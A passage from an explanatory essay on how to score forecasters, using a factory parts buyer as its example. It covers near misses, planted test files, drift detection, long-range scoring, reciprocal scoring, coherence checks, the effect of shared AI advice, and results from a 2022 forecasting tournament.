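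Near misses are closer to the event. Of the airport forecasters' 529 false alarms, 108 preceded ceilings between 1,000 and 1,900 feet. Those warnings were less wrong than warnings followed by a clear sky, but both count equally as false alarms in an ordinary tally. For the buyer, a near miss might be a day when the factory has less than one day's supply of a part.

Scoring near misses assumes that they have the same causes as disasters and that people record them consistently. If most near misses come from small suppliers and most stoppages from port strikes, a buyer who forecasts near misses well may still forecast stoppages badly. If the warehouse starts to record low stock more carefully, near misses will seem to become more common and the buyer will seem to have grown complacent. An automatic stock count is safer than people's reports. She could also forecast the number of days' supply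 left and use the weighted score, with extra weight on anything below two days. An order that leaves half a day's supply would then count for more than one that leaves a day and a half, and nobody would have to decide which was a near miss.

### Planted cases

Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. An employer could test the buyer's forecasts in a similar way by adding files to her queue from past orders that stopped the production line, with the names and dates changed. Before she acted on one of these files, the software would tell her it was a test.

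Planting files that contain obvious warning signs is the quickest way to test whether one person still recognises danger. Suppose she used to give at least a 5% chance of a stoppage to 80% of such files and now does so for only 60%. About 30 planted files would probably reveal the decline, which would take about seven months at one file a week. The software could also show a low AI forecast beside some of the files, to test whether she still objects when the AI misses the warning signs.

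Planted cases test resolution much better than calibration. If one file in 20 is a planted disaster and 1% of the real orders stop the line, about 6% of the files in a buyer's queue end in a stoppage. If she knows this, she should raise her forecasts, which will then be too high for the real orders alone. If she doesn't, she may still become more watchful because she keeps finding disasters, and her performance could fall once the test ends.

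The planted files must also resemble future disasters, but old cases contain only the warning signs that someone thought to record, and the next stoppage may have a new cause. The test also needs harmless files, or she could pass by giving every suspicious order a high probability.

### Can one person's drift be detected?

Scoring can reveal large errors. If the buyer makes five forecasts a week and puts the risk of a stoppage at 1% when it is really 5%, the number of stoppages alone would probably reveal the error within five months. Drift is harder to detect because she must compare two periods. Detecting a rise in stoppages from 1% to 2% of the orders she puts at 1% takes about 1,800 forecasts in each period, or seven years before the change and seven after it. Her suppliers and the AI would also change over those 14 years. If the event has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the outcomes in her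 own log will almost never reveal a gradual decline in her calibration.

A change in the forecasts themselves is much easier to detect, because this doesn't require any stoppages. Every year, the software could give her the same ten files, disguised and without the AI's answer. Suppose two forecasts she makes for the same file typically differ by a factor of two in either direction. The average over ten files would then typically vary by a factor of only about 1.25, so an overall halving of her forecasts would be clear. This works only if she doesn't recognise the files and they stay typical of her work.

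This test can't show whether the old or the new forecasts were better calibrated. She may have learned that the factory now keeps more spare stock, which would make lower forecasts right for her current orders. The reasons she noted beside each forecast may settle that. If they don't, her forecasts of long delays and her results on planted files can show whether she has become worse at spotting trouble. But we usually won't know whether the events she forecasts at 1% still happen about 1% of the time.

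## What can be scored when the outcome is years away?

The factory designs its pumps around particular suppliers' parts, so the buyer also has to judge which suppliers will still be in business in five years. Suppose she makes 40 such forecasts a year, giving each supplier an 80% chance of surviving, but only 72% of those she assesses from January 2027 onward will survive. As with the late orders, detecting a gap of that size takes about 170 forecasts. She will make the last of them in spring 2031 and learn its outcome in spring 2036. By then the factory will have replaced its AI several times, and someone else may have her job. The log will measure how well she judged suppliers with the AIs of 2027 to 2031, which is little help to anyone deciding how to work in 2036.

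Early results will also mislead her, because a closure settles a forecast immediately, while a survival settles it only after five years. If she is calibrated, about eight of 40 suppliers will close within five years, perhaps three of them in the first two. After two years, those three will be her only settled cases, and she will seem to have been wrong every time.

Some long forecasts never settle. Open Philanthropy, a US funder, has examined old long-range forecasts and notes that many were too vague to check. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to settle if an agency stops measuring the outcome reliably. The buyer should therefore name a second data source in her settlement criteria.

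### Does accuracy fall with distance?

On PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record forecasts, distant forecasts seem to be better than near ones. The average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts that settled within a year and 0.140 for those that took more than five years. On Metaculus, the crowd's forecasts were slightly worse when the outcome was further away, scoring 0.151 with less than a year to go and about 0.17 with more.

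Neither comparison isolates the effect of distance, because people ask different questions about the far future. PredictionBook's users gave probabilities closer to 0% and 100% for distant events. If those probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, the expected score would still have improved from 0.138 to 0.118, which accounts for nearly all the apparent gain.

On both sites, distant events happened less often than forecasters expected. One correction, fitted to the more active PredictionBook users, lowers a 70% forecast to 64% if the question is settled within a year and to 49% if that takes more than five years. The correction is only a rough guide, because few forecasts ran longer than five years and the corrected forecasts were still not well calibrated on new data. Most of the questions were about whether something would change, and forecasters may have given too little weight to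 how rarely things change.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of this problem because its forecasters judged the same countries over three time horizons. In 1988 and 1997, 47 forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table gives Brier scores, including the score for always forecasting the actual frequency of such events, which nobody could have known beforehand.

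| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Scores get worse as forecasts look further ahead, partly because more events have time to happen, so comparing them with the score from forecasting the actual frequency is more useful. On questions about borders, forecasters beat that benchmark by about a third at five and ten years but by only about a tenth at 25. The nuclear experts' score was still half the benchmark at 25 years.

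Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so the results won't carry over to faster-moving ones. The nuclear results also depend on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters' calibration penalties were tiny, at 0.002 or 0.003, but with so few events, different political developments in one country could have changed the results.

### Shorter questions that lead to the long one

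The buyer can forecast a related event whose outcome will be known before 2031. Suppose she gives a foundry a 30% chance of closing by the end of 2031 and a 20% chance of losing its largest customer by the end of 2027. If it loses the customer, she will raise her forecast of closure to 70%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 20%. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30.

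She can't score the 70% forecast until 2031, but at the end of 2027 she can score the 20% forecast, along with similar ones for other suppliers. She can also check whether she revises her long forecast as she said she would. If the foundry loses the customer and she raises it only to 40%, not 70%, either she has learned something reassuring or she never believed the 70%.

A leading question is useful if the answer would change the long forecast a lot. One way to measure this is the average squared change in the forecast, here 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04. Her uncertainty about the closure, measured as in the Brier score, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the question should remove about 19% of it. Asking whether the foundry will renew its insurance would remove only about 0.2% if the answer would move her forecast to 32% or 28%, and she thinks both equally likely, so she would get a quick score that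 has almost nothing to do with closures.

People who are well calibrated on short-term questions tend to be better calibrated on long-term ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, cite a correlation of 0.53 from Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, whose forecasts mostly covered one to five years. This means short-term calibration accounts for about 28% of the variation between people in long-term calibration. Because the correlation compares different people, it doesn't show that when one person's short-term calibration drifts, her long-term calibration drifts too.

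### Scoring against other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring replaces the unknown outcome with a second group's median forecast. Two panels of skilled forecasters answer the same question separately, and each person tries to predict the other panel's median. If the buyer says 25% and the median of a panel at another factory is 35%, her penalty is (0.25 − 0.35)² = 0.01, and she can learn it the same day.

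Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argue that if everyone expects the other panel to work hard, the best way to predict its forecast is to work out the right answer. They also give an example of how the method can fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have settled on any of these numbers, nobody gains by changing their own answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the modelling, only 500 million is stable.

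The method also discourages people from using information that only they have. Suppose the buyer hears from a lorry driver that the foundry's furnace is failing, and each member of the other panel has a 10% chance of hearing the same. In a panel of 50, at least one member would almost certainly have heard, since the chance that none had is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. In a panel of five, the chance that none had is 59%, so the buyer would probably do best to leave the news out of her forecast.

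Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win a bonus for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third by lottery. On the main measure, both incentives improved the typical person's accuracy by nearly 0.2 standard deviations over the lottery, with no detectable difference between them. On a second measure, based on each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than scoring by outcome (p = 0.03). The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder, but not that someone who matches a panel today will be right in five years.

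A forecast of what share of people will give an answer isn't the same as a probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a panel of AI experts estimated what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average estimate was 23%. The Institute first reported this as a probability, then corrected the wording after a critic objected. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, but so would someone who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will.

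Reciprocal scoring is one form of peer prediction, a family of methods that score people's answers against each other's. A simpler form measures the squared distance between each person's ordinary forecast and the group's consensus. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study in which 175 people forecast 11 events. People who were closer to the consensus on some of the events tended to have better Brier scores on the others, with a correlation of 0.44. The measure was slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than good ones. The events settled within months, so this is again evidence about short-term forecasts.

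Scoring people by their distance from the consensus penalizes anyone who is right when the rest of the group is wrong. A method called Bayesian truth serum tries to fix this by asking people for both their own answer and their guess at how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose ten buyers expect, on average, that two of them will say the foundry will close, but four say so. Those four score well. The method favors such answers because people with inside knowledge often know that few others share it. It has improved accuracy on questions where the obvious answer is wrong, but that doesn't establish that it works for forecasts five years ahead.

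In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using scores based on other people's forecasts alongside ordinary accuracy scores. They acknowledge that the gains in knowledge might reach only one to five years ahead.

### Checking that forecasts fit together

A buyer's own forecasts can contradict each other, and she can find this out without waiting for any outcome. If a supplier has a chance *f* of closing in each five-year period, and the risk stays constant, its chance of closing within *T* periods is

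1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If the chance is 20% in the first five years, a constant risk gives 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. A forecaster who says 20%, 50% and 80% is 14 and 13 points above those later figures. The forecasters that Tetlock and colleagues studied differed from the formula by 8 points on average, and most of those who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts too little. But the risk may not be constant. If the foundry has a large loan due in 2033, a steeper rise makes sense, so it is worth asking the buyer to explain a mismatch before calling it an error.

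Revisions provide another check. If she is calibrated and uses new information properly, she shouldn't be able to predict which way her forecast will move next. So, on average over many questions, the sum of her squared revisions should equal the fall in her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), where p is her forecast. Suppose her forecast for one supplier goes from 30% to 50%, back to 30%, up to 50% and back to 30%. Her squared revisions add up to 0.16, but her uncertainty hasn't fallen, because it starts and ends at 0.21. If this happens with many suppliers, she is overreacting to news. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that most forecasters in a large US tournament revised too much by this standard.

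More coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, at least when outcomes are months away. In the reviewed research, scores on an 18-question coherence test had a correlation of 0.50 with forecasting accuracy. People who made larger revisions to their forecasts tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.45 between revision size and error on other questions.

A set of forecasts can be coherent and still far too low. A buyer who forecasts a 2% risk over five years and 4% over ten passes the constant-risk test, and so does one who forecasts 20% and 36%. If a buyer drifts from the higher pair to the lower one over several years, the test won't detect the change.

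### When everyone has asked the same AI

All these substitutes become less reliable when people consult the same AI. If Anna, Bob and Charlie each ask a chatbot instead of doing a quick search, all three can expect the others to get much the same answer. If both panels copy an AI that gives every supplier an 8% chance of closing, their reciprocal scores will be perfect. The AI can also make the ten-year forecasts consistent with the five-year ones. If 20% of the suppliers then close, the forecasts will have been 12 points too low without the checks revealing the error.

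Agreement between different AI products isn't much safer. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking a forecasting system from FutureSearch for the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, a system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The human's answer adds some reassurance, but such systems usually run on a few leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude, so the two companies' answers may not be independent.

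The loss is easy to calculate. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging them reduces the variance of the error to this share of a single forecast's:

r + (1 − r)/n

When ten people's forecasts have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of their average is 0.28 of a single forecaster's, so the group is equivalent to between three and four independent forecasters. With the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro found between three companies' models in 2024, the share is 0.79, and ten forecasters are equivalent to little more than one. People who all rely on AI advice could move from the first case towards the second, even as their agreement makes them seem more reliable.

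The buyer's log can partly show how much the AI contributes to agreement between panels, because it contains their first forecasts. If two panels' first forecasts typically differ by 15 points and their final forecasts by 4, the AI has produced most of the agreement. A manager who uses reciprocal scoring should apply it to first forecasts, which both panels should make without AI. Even then, people who have used the same AI for years may have picked up its general outlook.

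### The tournament of 2022

The best test so far of long-range forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions ran to the end of the century, and others were meant as early warnings. By 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

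Forecasters badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
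| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

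Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. This is a reason for caution about reciprocal scoring, which uses a panel's median as a stand-in for the truth. If a forecaster had given AI a 30% chance of Olympiad gold and the other panel's median was the superforecasters' 2.3%, her reciprocal penalty would have been 0.077, while someone who matched the panel would have had none. After AI won gold, her Brier score would have been 0.49, better than the 0.95 of the person who matched the panel.

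The Institute also hoped that early accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100, so the scores can't resolve the argument between optimists and pessimists. Short questions may still be a useful guide, since nobody yet knows which long-range estimates are right. The next group of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

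### One miss and many misses

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, which top forecasters had given a 5% chance. That result alone is modest evidence against them, since even a calibrated forecaster has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 unrelated 5% events occur. If a critic had put the chance at 30% beforehand, the result would be six times as likely under the critic's forecast as under theirs. Even for a critic who had been certain, the ratio would be only 20. Judging the forecasters by this question alone would also count a conspicuous miss while ignoring the rest of their forecasts.

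A run of misses seems much more damning. If the four AI results in the tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply that the chance of all four was

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 32,000. But all four depended on how fast AI improved. The superforecasters might have thought there was a 2.3% chance of very rapid progress, which would produce all four results together. In that case they suffered a single surprise with odds of about one in 43. For the experts, the same two calculations give one in 500 and one in 12.

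These errors stem from the same assumption about the speed of AI, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence that a forecaster is badly calibrated in general. The climate forecasts erred in the other direction, which also suggests that these forecasters weren't simply too cautious about technology. But the errors do cast doubt on the shared assumption. Someone who underestimated AI progress on four tests in 2022 should revise every other forecast that depends on how fast AI improves, including those that won't be resolved for decades.

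Misses in the same direction in successive years are stronger evidence of poor calibration than several in one year. Suppose that each January a forecaster states the level she thinks AI is as likely to exceed as to fall short of by December, and she learns the result before the next January. If she is calibrated, she should be too low about half the time, whatever happened before, because she can learn from each miss. The chance of her being too low five years running would then be one in 32. Five-year forecasts don't allow this test until the first one settles, so a person who makes them should also answer yearly questions.

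Alexander writes that leading forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts he spoke to don't see a problem. To settle the disagreement, someone would need to choose a set of questions each January and score them all, because a list of failures compiled afterwards leaves out the successes.
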